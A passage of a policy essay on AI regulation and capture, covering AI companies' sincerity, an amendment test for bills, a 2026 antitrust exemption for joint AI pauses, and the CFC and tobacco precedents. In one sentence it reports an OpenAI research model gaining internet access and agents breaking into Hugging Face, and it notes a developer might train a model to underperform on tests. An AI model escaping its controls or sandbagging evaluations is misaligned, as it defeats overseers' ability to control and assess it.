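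A subtler objection to Alexander is that interest can shape a belief without making it insincere. Some of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed said deep believers tend to leave universities for frontier companies. Others said the companies, which have to please investors, are tempted to exaggerate what their systems can do. Academics are under pressure too. One said colleagues might dismiss as a crackpot anyone who raised the subject, and a researcher at a company thought academics feared for their funding. If these accounts are right, both groups may be honest and still have drifted towards the view that suits their employers.

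It is therefore better to test each of a proposer's beliefs separately. Amodei's fear of superintelligence goes back to at least 2013, and his wish for cooperation to at least 2017. Neither date is evidence that he sincerely believes a careful company should stay at the frontier and build dangerous systems before careless ones do. That is the belief Anthropic's business depends on, and the one self-interest is most likely to have shaped.

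In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticized Alexander's preferred plan by comparing it to a domineering American entrepreneur's plan to win the AI race. Under Alexander's plan, responsible companies would build the most powerful AI first and use their lead to make it safer. Buterin found the entrepreneur's plan crude and Alexander's thoughtful, but thought that in practice they amounted to "basically the exact same thing". People who sincerely believed in either plan would build as fast as they could.

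### OpenAI's record

There is good evidence that Sam Altman believed early on that AI was dangerous. In a February 2015 blog post, months before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May 2023 he asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable models. Later that month he and two colleagues published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which proposed an international authority that could inspect systems above a threshold of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict their use. They also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how fast capabilities grow each year.

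*Time* reported in June 2023, citing documents it had obtained, that OpenAI had privately lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI Act. In a September 2022 paper, the company had told officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system, a category that carries heavy duties under the Act.

OpenAI's lobbying against heavy duties on GPT-3 was consistent with what Altman and his colleagues had already proposed. They had asked for strict oversight of future superintelligence, but had written that existing systems carried risks comparable to those of other internet technologies, and they wanted to spare less capable models "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". Someone who honestly believed this would have lobbied as OpenAI did, but so would a company that was happy to regulate products it didn't yet sell and keen to protect the ones it did. The lobbying is therefore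 good evidence that OpenAI opposed some rules on itself, but poor evidence of its motives.

The pause of 2026 is equally hard to interpret. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, as it explained in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Eleven days without frontier training is expensive, and OpenAI's competitors were free to continue. But the pause followed an incident in which one of OpenAI's research models had gained limited access to the internet, and in July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A company that cared only about money might also have stopped work to repair its defences and avoid a worse incident and lawsuits. A pause that lasted well beyond the repairs, or one that OpenAI took without an incident of its own, would have been better evidence of sincerity. OpenAI applied a proposed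 rule to itself at less expense than the pause when it published its pretraining loss.

### The opponents' record

Sacks and Baker are investors, Andreessen's firm backs start-ups, and LeCun has founded a company. LeCun played down the danger for years before founding it, which counts in his favour, though Meta employed him for most of that time and had its own reasons to welcome the message. Rivals who endorse the warnings deserve the same scrutiny. Legum quotes Elon Musk, whose AI company competes with Anthropic and OpenAI, as saying that people should believe the staff who call those companies' models dangerous. Musk may be right, but he could also benefit if people believe his competitors' models are dangerous.

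Opponents of a rule rarely have to give anything up for their position, because they want things to stay as they are. Applying the amendment test to their objections is more useful. If someone objects that a bill would ruin start-ups, exempting start-ups should soften the objection. SB 53 already spared smaller companies its heaviest duties when Sacks complained in October 2025 that state regulation was damaging start-ups, which may mean start-ups were not his whole reason. However, he was talking about state laws in general, and start-ups themselves dispute that such exemptions protect them.

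Another check is whether opponents apply their argument even when it goes against their own interests. Sacks has warned that safety rules would hold America back while China adopted none. According to Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Alexander has called critics of safety rules inconsistent because they cite competition with China as a reason not to regulate but support selling it advanced chips. He estimated that the rules add at most 1 or 2 per cent to training costs, while export policy could decide whether America has 30 times China's computing power or 1.7 times. At least part of this criticism could apply to Sacks, who in March 2026 also objected to companies needing Washington's permission to sell AI chips abroad. Supporters of chip exports reply that sales keep foreign companies dependent on American technology. People could sincerely believe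 that whether or not they own shares in a chip company.

Sacks made his best argument when he stopped relying on motive. Five months after accusing Anthropic of fear-mongering, he allowed on the *All-In* podcast of 27 March that the company might have an ideological reason for its proposals rather than a wish to shut out competitors, MRC Free Speech America reported. "Regardless", he said, the proposals amounted to regulatory capture because they would create moats that new entrants could not overcome. "Capture" is still the wrong word, because he had not yet shown that this effect would harm the public, but proof that Amodei believes everything he says would not refute the new objection. Anyone can test it by working out what a new entrant would have to pay under a particular bill.

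Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) goes further by blaming the fear of superintelligence itself for decisions that make AI less transparent and more consolidated, which would make sincerity part of the problem.

### When two motives predict the same conduct

OpenAI's lobbying, its pause and Anthropic's reluctance to slow down alone are all about as likely from a sincere company as from a self-interested one. The likelihood ratio in each case is therefore close to 1, and more examples of the same kind won't change the assessment much. An accurate assessment would say that the evidence cannot separate these motives. A reader who picks a motive anyway will probably pick the one that suits their opinion of the company.

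The next step is to judge the proposal twice, once assuming the proposer is sincere and once assuming it isn't. If the verdict is the same both times, the question of motive never needs to be resolved. If the verdict changes, some clause depends on the proposer's good faith, and it may be possible to rewrite that clause.

Suppose that a bill lets a company choose its own evaluator. On an invented scale, the clause is worth 8 to the public if the company is sincere and picks a strict evaluator, and 1 if it is insincere and picks a lenient one. A version in which a public body makes the choice is worth 6 in either case, because officials are slower and know less about the models. If q is the probability that the company is sincere, the original clause is better only when

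8q + 1(1 − q) > 6

which means that q must be above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Someone who is 95 per cent sure of Amodei should prefer to let Anthropic choose, and someone who is 50 per cent sure should prefer the public body. If the evidence can't settle which of them is nearer the truth, the public body is the safer choice, since it gives up 2 points if the company is sincere and saves 5 if it isn't.

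## Testing whether another design would give the same safety

The last step is to look for a less restrictive alternative, meaning another rule that gives about the same safety with less harm to competition. Letting a public body, instead of the company, choose the evaluator was a small example. Courts have long experience with this kind of search because they often judge laws that protect the public and also happen to protect somebody's business.

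### How courts judge rules with mixed purposes

Madison, Wisconsin, once made it illegal to sell milk as pasteurised unless a plant within five miles of the city centre had processed it. The rule had a real health purpose, which was to keep plants within reach of the city's inspectors, but it also shut out Dean Milk, an Illinois company with plants 65 and 85 miles away. In *Dean Milk Co. v. Madison* (1951), the Supreme Court did not find that the city had lied about its reasons. It struck the rule down because Madison had other reasonable ways to protect health. The city could have sent inspectors to the distant plants and charged the company for the trip, or accepted milk that met standards as high as its own.

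The case falls under the Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts infer from it that a state or city may not favour its own businesses over outsiders. They first ask whether a challenged law discriminates against outside firms in its wording, purpose or effect. If it does, the state must show that the law has a legitimate aim that no non-discriminatory rule would adequately serve, and few laws pass this test. In *Hunt v. Washington State Apple Advertising Commission* (1977), the Court struck down a North Carolina labelling rule that hurt Washington apple growers, and said it did not need to find a protectionist motive.

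A law that treats everyone alike faces a gentler test, from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Courts uphold it unless its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. How much burden they tolerate depends partly on whether the state could achieve as much with less effect on trade. In *Pike*, Arizona had ordered a melon grower to pack its cantaloupes inside the state so that the boxes would carry Arizona's name. The grower already packed them 31 miles away in California and would have had to build a new plant for about $200,000. The Court thought the reputation of Arizona's melons was too slight a reason to require this. Pike balancing has since lost some of its standing. In 2023, when the Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, several justices doubted that judges could weigh such different things against each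 other.

The World Trade Organization (WTO), which settles trade disputes between governments, has had to decide whether taxes or regulations protect domestic producers. In a 1996 case about Japan's taxes on spirits, the WTO's Appellate Body declined to search for what legislators had intended. It wrote that the "design, the architecture, and the revealing structure" of a measure usually show whether it is applied to protect domestic producers.

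A dispute over Chilean spirits a few years later shows what such a structure looks like. Chile taxed spirits of up to 35 per cent alcohol at 27 per cent. The rate then rose by four points for each extra degree, reaching 47 per cent for anything above 39. Chile said that one of its aims was to discourage strong drink. A tax aimed only at strong drink could have risen steadily with the alcohol content, but this one was flat except for a 20-point rise over a few degrees. About three-quarters of Chilean production paid the lowest rate, while about 95 per cent of competing imports paid the highest. The Appellate Body ruled against Chile. A reader can examine a computing or revenue threshold in an AI bill the same way, by listing which companies fall just above and just below it and asking whether the danger also changes at that point.

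WTO judges also ask about alternatives. South Korea made shops sell imported beef separately from Korean beef, to stop them passing off the cheaper imports as Korean. Korea already used inspections, record-keeping and fines against similar frauds, and the WTO's Appellate Body found that Korea had not shown why these would not be enough for beef.

In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the people enforcing a safety rule also gained from it. Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists. Other businesses had begun whitening teeth at lower prices, and dentists complained to the board, mostly about the prices and seldom about injuries. The board sent at least 47 official letters ordering people to stop, and the cheaper providers left the market. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, found plenty of evidence that the cheaper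 providers' service was safe. The board claimed the immunity from antitrust law that states have, but the Supreme Court ruled that a board controlled by active members of the trade it regulates gets that immunity only if the state actively supervises it. The Court also observed that professional ethics and the wish to keep out competitors can blend so that even the professionals find them hard to tell apart. The same worry applies to the FINRA-style body for AI that Amodei and Hassabis favour.

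American law is far more lenient towards people who merely ask for a rule. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, companies may lobby together for a law even if their only purpose is to ruin a competitor. In *Noerr* (1961), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to a publicity campaign that railways had funded to get laws passed against long-distance lorries. The doctrine does not cover shams, such as filing baseless objections just to tie a competitor up in hearings. It protects the right to petition the government whether or not the resulting law is good, so Anthropic's lobbying could be lawful even if its bill were bad.

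In the Commerce Clause and WTO cases, the judges paid more attention to a rule's effects than to its stated purpose, and in several they asked whether a less harmful measure would have achieved the same goal. When a rule discriminated against outsiders, they required the government defending it to explain why the alternative would fail. This is sensible because the defender usually knows the most about the rule. No court would apply the Commerce Clause tests to a federal AI statute, since they restrain states and cities, but the same reasoning works for judging one.

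### The amendment test

A reviewer can apply this reasoning to a bill by taking each clause that helps the proposer, deleting it or replacing it with a version that helps less, and asking how much safety would be lost. The earlier amendment tested Northgate's sincerity by asking whether it would keep campaigning after losing its advantage. Here the proposer's reaction doesn't matter, because the amendment tests how much safety the clause adds.

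The earlier formula for net benefit also works for single clauses. If a disaster would do $500 billion of harm, each 0.01 percentage points of yearly risk adds $50 million a year in expected harm. Suppose a clause lets only three established firms evaluate models, and that this costs the public $120 million a year in higher fees and lost competition. If opening the list to any qualified evaluator would raise the yearly risk from 0.80 to 0.81 per cent, the clause should be removed, because the added $50 million in expected harm is less than the $120 million saved. If the risk would rise to 0.83 per cent, the added harm would be $150 million, and the clause is worth keeping no matter how much the three firms gain from it.

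Five amendments come up again and again in AI bills.

Exempting small firms, as SB 53's revenue threshold mostly does, removes the advantage that large companies get from fixed costs. But the exemption reduces safety if a small company trains a dangerous model. A bill can limit that loss by excusing small firms from paperwork but not from tests, and by funding their tests with a levy on the largest developers.

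Duties that rise with a model's capability apply regardless of who made the model. A newcomer with a modest model has light duties, while the heaviest fall on the leading developers, who are often the ones proposing the rule. But somebody has to test a model before anyone knows which duties apply, and a developer might train its model to do badly on the test.

An expiry date makes legislators reconsider a rule that has come to protect established firms from dangers that no longer exist. It can also remove a useful protection by accident. Congress set the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to expire after ten years, and it lapsed for several weeks in autumn 2025 because Congress had not renewed it in time.

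Open standards let any company comply by any method that works, without buying the proposer's technology. But a standard that anyone can read can still shut out rival methods if companies with a stake in the outcome control the vote. In the dispute behind *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a private association that anyone could join was about to approve plastic pipe for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipe, who argued that plastic was a fire hazard, recruited 230 people to join and vote against it, and won by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court refused to treat this as protected lobbying.

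Good experimental evidence supports the last amendment, which stops companies from choosing and paying their own evaluators. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random half of 473 factories, the regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. The auditors of those factories were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment made these changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging whether a model could escape its developer's control.

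#### Benefits that no amendment can remove

Sometimes the same clause both helps the proposer and makes people safer. Maine banned imports of live baitfish, which helped its own baitfish dealers. In *Maine v. Taylor* (1986), the Supreme Court upheld the ban because imported fish could carry parasites into Maine's waters and nobody had a satisfactory way of inspecting them. The Court did not require Maine to wait for an inspection method that might be developed later.

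A rule that keeps dangerous AI models off the market will likewise help any company whose models are safe enough to sell. Nobody can remove that gain without letting the dangerous models back in, so the decision depends on whether the rule is worth having with that benefit included. A critic can still ask whether all of the benefit is necessary. If the law had required Maine to keep checking whether a good inspection method existed, the state's dealers would have lost their protection as soon as someone invented one.

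### The 2026 antitrust exemption

AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption is a good exercise because there is a bill to read and the accusation against it is serious.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. Courts condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explained that a joint pause in AI development looks a lot like one of these. A company that pauses alone runs little legal risk, because it has made no agreement, but it achieves little. Commitments, ways to verify them and penalties for breaking them would make a joint pause more effective, but they would also prove an illegal agreement.

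Pleading safety might not help in an antitrust case. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thought a court might be more lenient toward a pause triggered by an independent test, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from the companies. But a company's lawyers also have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

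#### What the bill would allow

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 23 July 2026, seven weeks before Amodei's call for a slowdown. The bill would protect companies when they exchange information and assistance about certain security risks, and when they agree to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI to reduce those risks.

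The bill lists six risks:

- theft, copying or weaponisation of AI by China or another hostile state
- serious help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- loss of people's ability to oversee or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself in a way likely to cause any of the above
- weak security that could lead to any of the above or that benefits a hostile state

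The companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with such a risk, and that no more than an insubstantial part of their conduct served any other purpose. Before a joint delay, they would have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the restriction, but they would not have to wait for permission. The public would not see the notice. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop them if they failed to prove their purpose or if the delay was likely to increase the risks overall.

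The Office of Sen. Jim Banks, in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), said that the bill explicitly prohibits price-fixing, market division, boycotts and other anticompetitive conduct. In the bill's text, however, that prohibition applies only to sharing information and doesn't mention joint delays. A plain price-fixing deal would still be unprotected, because the bill protects only agreements to delay or limit AI. Market division is more worrying, because two companies could agree that one will hold back its biology models and the other its cyber models, describe each delay as a precaution, and leave each other a market without competition. They would still have to persuade a court that safety was their exclusive purpose, so the court would have to judge their motives.

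The press release also focused on Chinese espionage, while the bill would cover slowing down AI for reasons unrelated to China. Someone who read only the release could support the bill without knowing this.

#### The case for a narrow exemption

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* makes the case at length. It discloses that its authors had developed an earlier proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the senators on the bill and supports it.

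Their main example is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of a better one. Chinese developers have used this to copy American models. If several American companies have comparable models, access to any one of them may be enough, so a company that restricts its own model achieves little unless the others do the same. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for safety, testified that distillation had helped shrink the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. He said antitrust law had made the Forum's members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had kept them from discussing how to counter it.

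Most of this evidence about fear of antitrust law comes from the companies, their employees and their trade group. A company that does not want to share its methods could use the law as an excuse, and Just Security accepts that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. But the legal uncertainty is real, since the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024, and the engineers' case is public.

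#### The cartel objection

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson put the objection most clearly in September. Speaking for himself, he said that companies were asking for barriers to entry that would protect their position, and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when they also wanted an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The Trump administration later called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). That request was for a broad exemption, so the description may not apply to a narrow one.

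Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion a year on training new models, mostly to avoid losing customers to each other. If they agree to stop for six months, each saves $5 billion and keeps its customers, who go on paying for the old models. They save this money whether or not the danger is real. But a third company could spoil the arrangement by continuing to train new models and taking their customers. The two therefore have a reason to want rules that keep a third company out, which is why Ferguson was right to look at the two requests together.

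Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a suit in which customers allege that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paid subscribers. The allegation is unproven, but the suit shows that the companies' lawyers had reason to worry about such a claim.

#### Would guidance be enough?

The obvious alternative to an exemption is for the antitrust agencies to explain what they will tolerate. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust experts about this, and most wanted guidance without an exemption. One warned that companies working together have often used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition, and the steel-pipe vote fits that description. Another feared that a statute would soon be out of date, while agencies can easily amend or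 withdraw guidance. The Chamber, which represents businesses, chose the experts and printed their answers without names, so readers can assess the experts' reasons but not their interests. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argued similarly that several existing legal routes leave companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

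Guidance has one serious weakness, as Just Security pointed out, because it tells companies what federal agencies will do but doesn't bind customers or state governments, who can also sue. It would not have stopped the September lawsuit. The agencies issued guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks in 2014, and Congress still thought it necessary to pass a law the following year, though that doesn't prove the guidance had failed.

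Guidance might work nearly as well as an exemption for sharing information, though an exemption there would do little harm because the bill forbids the usual abuses. Guidance offers much less protection for joint delays, but exempting them could also do much more harm. Several amendments would reduce that harm. The time limits in the table are only suggestions.

| What the bill does about joint delays | Possible amendment | Safety that the amendment might cost |
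|---|---|---|
| Does not expressly forbid dividing markets or boycotts | Forbid both | Very little, if companies may still refuse to supply a user who poses a listed risk |
| Lets the companies decide that a risk exists | Require confirmation within 30 days by an evaluator they did not choose | Little, since the delay could start at once |
| Keeps the notice secret | Publish a summary after the danger has passed | Little, if the summary leaves out details that attackers could use |
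| Sets no limit on how long a delay lasts | End each delay after 90 days unless the companies file new evidence | Some, if the evidence is slow to gather |
| Has no expiry date | End the exemption after five years | Some, if Congress forgets to renew it |

The bill's supporters can't easily object to an expiry date in principle, because the 2015 cybersecurity law on which they modelled it had one.

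Felstead suggested a more thorough alternative, in which Congress would require developers to stop when a model crossed a set capability threshold. Most of the antitrust problem would disappear because the companies would be obeying the law rather than agreeing with each other, and the government would decide when a pause began. But a compulsory pause would also bind newcomers who would never have joined a voluntary one, so a badly chosen threshold could hurt competition more than the exemption would. Felstead thought Congress was unlikely to act soon, and under the standard the Supreme Court used in the Maine baitfish case, a law that Congress shows no sign of passing hardly counts as an alternative.

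The amendments would make it much harder to use the exemption for joint delays as cover for a cartel. The companies would still save money whenever they slowed down together, and that saving can't be separated from any safety gain. The saving is a reason to require outside confirmation of the danger, but not to forbid every joint delay.

An exemption could also come through other legislation. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill at one stage of its negotiation in 2026. Any new text needs its own test, since one missing sentence about boycotts can change the answer.

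### After the rule passes

A well-designed statute can still go wrong after it passes. Officials have to write detailed regulations, hire staff, choose tests and decide whom to punish, and the companies stay interested in these decisions long after newspapers stop covering them.

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) studied how this influence works. They reviewed the academic literature on regulatory capture and interviewed 17 AI policy experts about which outcomes would count as capture in the United States and how companies might bring them about. Fifteen of the 17 described agenda-setting, or steering what policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned managing the information that reaches officials. Seven mentioned influence through the media, and seven mentioned officials'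 deference to high-status people in the industry.

The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals at the expense of others. They were less worried about Sacks's version, in which companies obtain strict rules to keep competitors out. The study records what 17 experts thought in 2024, and so few people can't represent everyone who works on the subject. Its counts show how many experts thought of each channel, not how much influence passed through it, so the study is most useful as a list of places to look for capture.

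*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines how technologies that companies present as protective can affect the law in subtler ways. Some may help a company avoid existing rules. For example, a developer that trains on synthetic data can argue that privacy law no longer covers what it does. Others may shape future rules. When companies design the safety evaluations and alignment techniques, regulators may come to rely on voluntary standards that the industry controls. The paper is a legal and conceptual analysis and does not measure how often this happens. A technique can weaken oversight and still protect people, but the paper's argument gives officials a reason to check whether it does protect them before accepting it in place of a legal duty.

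The antitrust bill could open this channel. In a press release from Sen. Jim Banks's office, a Google vice president welcomed the bill partly because it would let companies collaborate on "much-needed standard and benchmarks". Shared benchmarks would probably be useful. But if the largest developers write them together and a short-staffed agency adopts them, those developers will have written the tests for their own models, and the tests may not suit a newcomer's different kind of model. The North Carolina dentists' board had the same weakness, and the Court's remedy was supervision by people outside the trade.

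Wei and colleagues recommended building technical expertise inside government and civil society, funding it independently of the companies, and requiring more openness about contacts between industry and officials. The statute can include some of this by specifying who may change a threshold, requiring the agency to disclose its meetings with companies, and funding enough engineers to scrutinise a benchmark before the agency adopts it. The amendment test also applies to any benchmark the agency adopts. Officials can ask which developers each of its questions favours, and whether a different question would catch the same danger.

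## Three past safety rules backed by companies that stood to gain

The AI bills of 2026 are too new to have results, so this section looks at three older safety rules that do. Each was backed by a company that stood to gain: a 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, a 2009 American law on tobacco, and a 2008 American law on children's products.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are cheap and non-toxic, and manufacturers once put them in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs reach the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects the ground from ultraviolet light. The reaction doesn't use up the chlorine, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. DuPont was the largest producer, with more than half of American capacity and nearly a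 quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997).

The company resisted at first. It asked politicians to wait two or three years for more research, and warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. It also promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment.

Johnson Wax stopped using CFCs in its aerosols in 1975, other brands did the same, and the US government then phased out most aerosol uses. European governments did not, and Maxwell and Briscoe report that American producers lost an estimated fifth of the world market because of the aerosol ban. Spare capacity kept the real price of CFCs flat for more than a decade. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped to organise a lobbying group against them. It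 later stopped funding its research on substitutes, which cost more than CFCs and had no market while CFCs were legal. Delay became easier to defend in the early 1980s, when the National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of ozone loss from more than 10 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent.

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which nobody had predicted. In June 1986, two DuPont scientists ran computer models with rising CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every case. That September, the company supported a worldwide limit on emissions. DuPont said that current emissions posed no immediate danger, but that emissions three to five times higher would do significant damage, and that nobody yet knew what rate of growth was safe.

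DuPont added that substitutes could be on sale in volume within about five years if someone provided the incentive that the market had not. Governments had to rely on the producers' word for much of this, because the producers knew the most about the chemistry, and DuPont had an interest in promising products it hoped to sell. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the case for phasing out CFCs became much stronger once the industry conceded that substitutes were possible.

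The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required countries to halve CFC production by about the end of the century. DuPont had wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition, while the EPA had wanted ten. Six months after the protocol, a scientific panel reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. An environmental lawyer said in the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* that "a late conversion is better than no conversion at all." In 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000.

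#### How much profit explains

Profit explains much of DuPont's change of position. CFCs earned the company little by 1986, and it expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs. Few competitors had the skill to make the substitutes, and customers would buy them only if governments restricted CFCs. EPA officials estimated that the treaty's cuts in CFC production could also bring the makers $7.2 billion in added profits by raising prices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty*.

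*Du Pont*, a critical case study by campaigners, points out that the company was still telling Congress in 1987 that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". DuPont may have been objecting mainly to the United States regulating alone. Its environmental manager believed that strict American limits were coming unless the industry acted, and a purely American law would again have left European competitors free to sell. Compared with such a law, a slower treaty that bound everyone was a commercial gain even if the substitutes failed.

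But the profit in substitutes can't be the whole explanation. Substitutes also needed a law to create their market in 1980, and DuPont fought it. European producers had much the same long-term interest in 1986 but accepted limits only reluctantly, partly because they suspected DuPont had made a technical breakthrough. By then CFC production was growing again, and DuPont's own scientists had told its managers what that growth would lead to. This was roughly the kind of evidence DuPont had promised in 1975 to act on.

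DuPont's account of its own motives deserves less weight. Glas wrote in *Du Pont's position on CFCs* that the company's position had followed the best available science, and another executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect in the week of the 1988 decision. But managers had already understood the commercial case for two years, so they had little need to discuss it that week. A vice-president did urge colleagues to announce first so that DuPont would get most of the public credit.

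Governments could decide whether to sign the Montreal Protocol without settling DuPont's motives, because most of the evidence of ozone loss came from scientists outside the company. Scientists still disagreed about the cause of the ozone hole when governments signed, but aircraft measurements soon linked it to chlorine.

DuPont also gained less than it had hoped. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning their circuit boards, which undercut the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Congress taxed CFCs, which took some of the windfall without loosening the limits on production. Congress also restricted HCFCs, a family of substitutes that damage ozone, though less than CFCs do.

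#### What happened to the ozone

By November 2026, countries had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the United Nations' Ozone Secretariat. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These dates come from the 2022 scientific assessment, as reported in the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

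Antarctic ozone has begun to recover, and the treaty is the likely cause. Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, compared satellite records with computer simulations and found that ozone has increased since 2005 at the heights and in the months expected from a fall in these chemicals.

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the ozone layer's recovery. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest since 1979. The Ozone Secretariat attributes the 2026 hole's size mainly to a strong ring of cold winds around Antarctica. Factories' continued use of some ozone-depleting chemicals as raw materials, which the treaty largely exempts, is a more lasting worry. Emissions of these chemicals could help delay recovery by up to a decade, according to research described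 in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

### Philip Morris and the tobacco law

Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, changed its position more abruptly. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes in the mid-1990s because they deliver an addictive drug, and the company fought the claim up to the Supreme Court. In February 2000, a month before the Court ruled for the industry, Philip Morris decided to seek FDA regulation. *Thank You for Regulating*, a law review article written before Congress passed the tobacco law, reports that some health advocates thought the company had legitimate reasons for the change, while cynics saw only self-interest.

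The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009) recounts that the Senate passed a similar bill in 2004 and the House passed one in 2008, but neither became law. The version President Obama signed in June 2009 gave the FDA power over how companies make, market and sell tobacco, but not the power to ban cigarettes outright. It restricted advertising and banned sweet and fruity flavours in cigarettes, though not menthol. Companies generally need the FDA's permission to sell cigarettes that were not on the market by 15 February 2007, but older brands can stay on sale without it.

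Philip Morris held a majority of the American cigarette market, according to the Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat ‘tobacco industry’* (2009). Reason's *The Long Wait for FDA-Approved Cancer Sticks* reported that its competitors complained the law would help the market leader solidify its position. Their complaint makes economic sense. Most smokers already know Marlboro, the company's main brand, so competitors need advertising more than Marlboro does. A competitor with a new cigarette also has to satisfy the FDA before selling it.

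Health groups backed the law anyway, and their knowledge that cigarettes were dangerous didn't depend on Philip Morris. ACS CAN, the cancer charity's lobbying arm, pointed out in *President to Sign Historic Legislation* (2009) that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year and would now be regulated for the first time, 45 years after the health warnings began. It was comparing the law with having no FDA authority over tobacco. Senator Bob Bennett, a Republican, compared it with a stricter law and opposed it because he thought it did too little to stop young people smoking and contained loopholes that helped the big tobacco companies.

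PR Watch's *The Untold Story* made an unusually pure argument from motive. It reasoned that Philip Morris would not support the bill unless the bill helped its profits, and that it was "practically an axiom" that whatever helped its profits would be bad for public health. The axiom is a decent rule of thumb for a company whose product kills its customers, but it fails in two cases. Philip Morris could profit by taking smokers from competitors, which leaves the number of smokers unchanged. It could also profit if weaker competition let it charge more, and people smoke less when cigarettes cost more. In most markets, the public is harmed when a rule that raises rivals' costs leads to higher prices, but in this one higher prices might save lives.

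#### Smoking and market shares since 2009

In official surveys, about 21 per cent of American adults smoked cigarettes in 2009 and about 11 per cent in 2023. The law can't account for all of that fall. Smoking had been declining for decades, the federal tax on a packet rose from 39 cents to $1.01 two months before the law passed, and many people later took up e-cigarettes instead.

The effect of one clause, the ban on flavoured cigarettes, is easier to isolate. In 2017 the economists Charles Courtemanche, Makayla Palmer and Michael Pesko examined surveys of teenagers from before and after the ban. The ban was associated with a 17 per cent fall in the chance that a teenager smoked cigarettes. But teenagers became more likely to use menthol cigarettes, cigars and pipes, which the ban did not cover, so the chance of using any tobacco fell by only 6 per cent.

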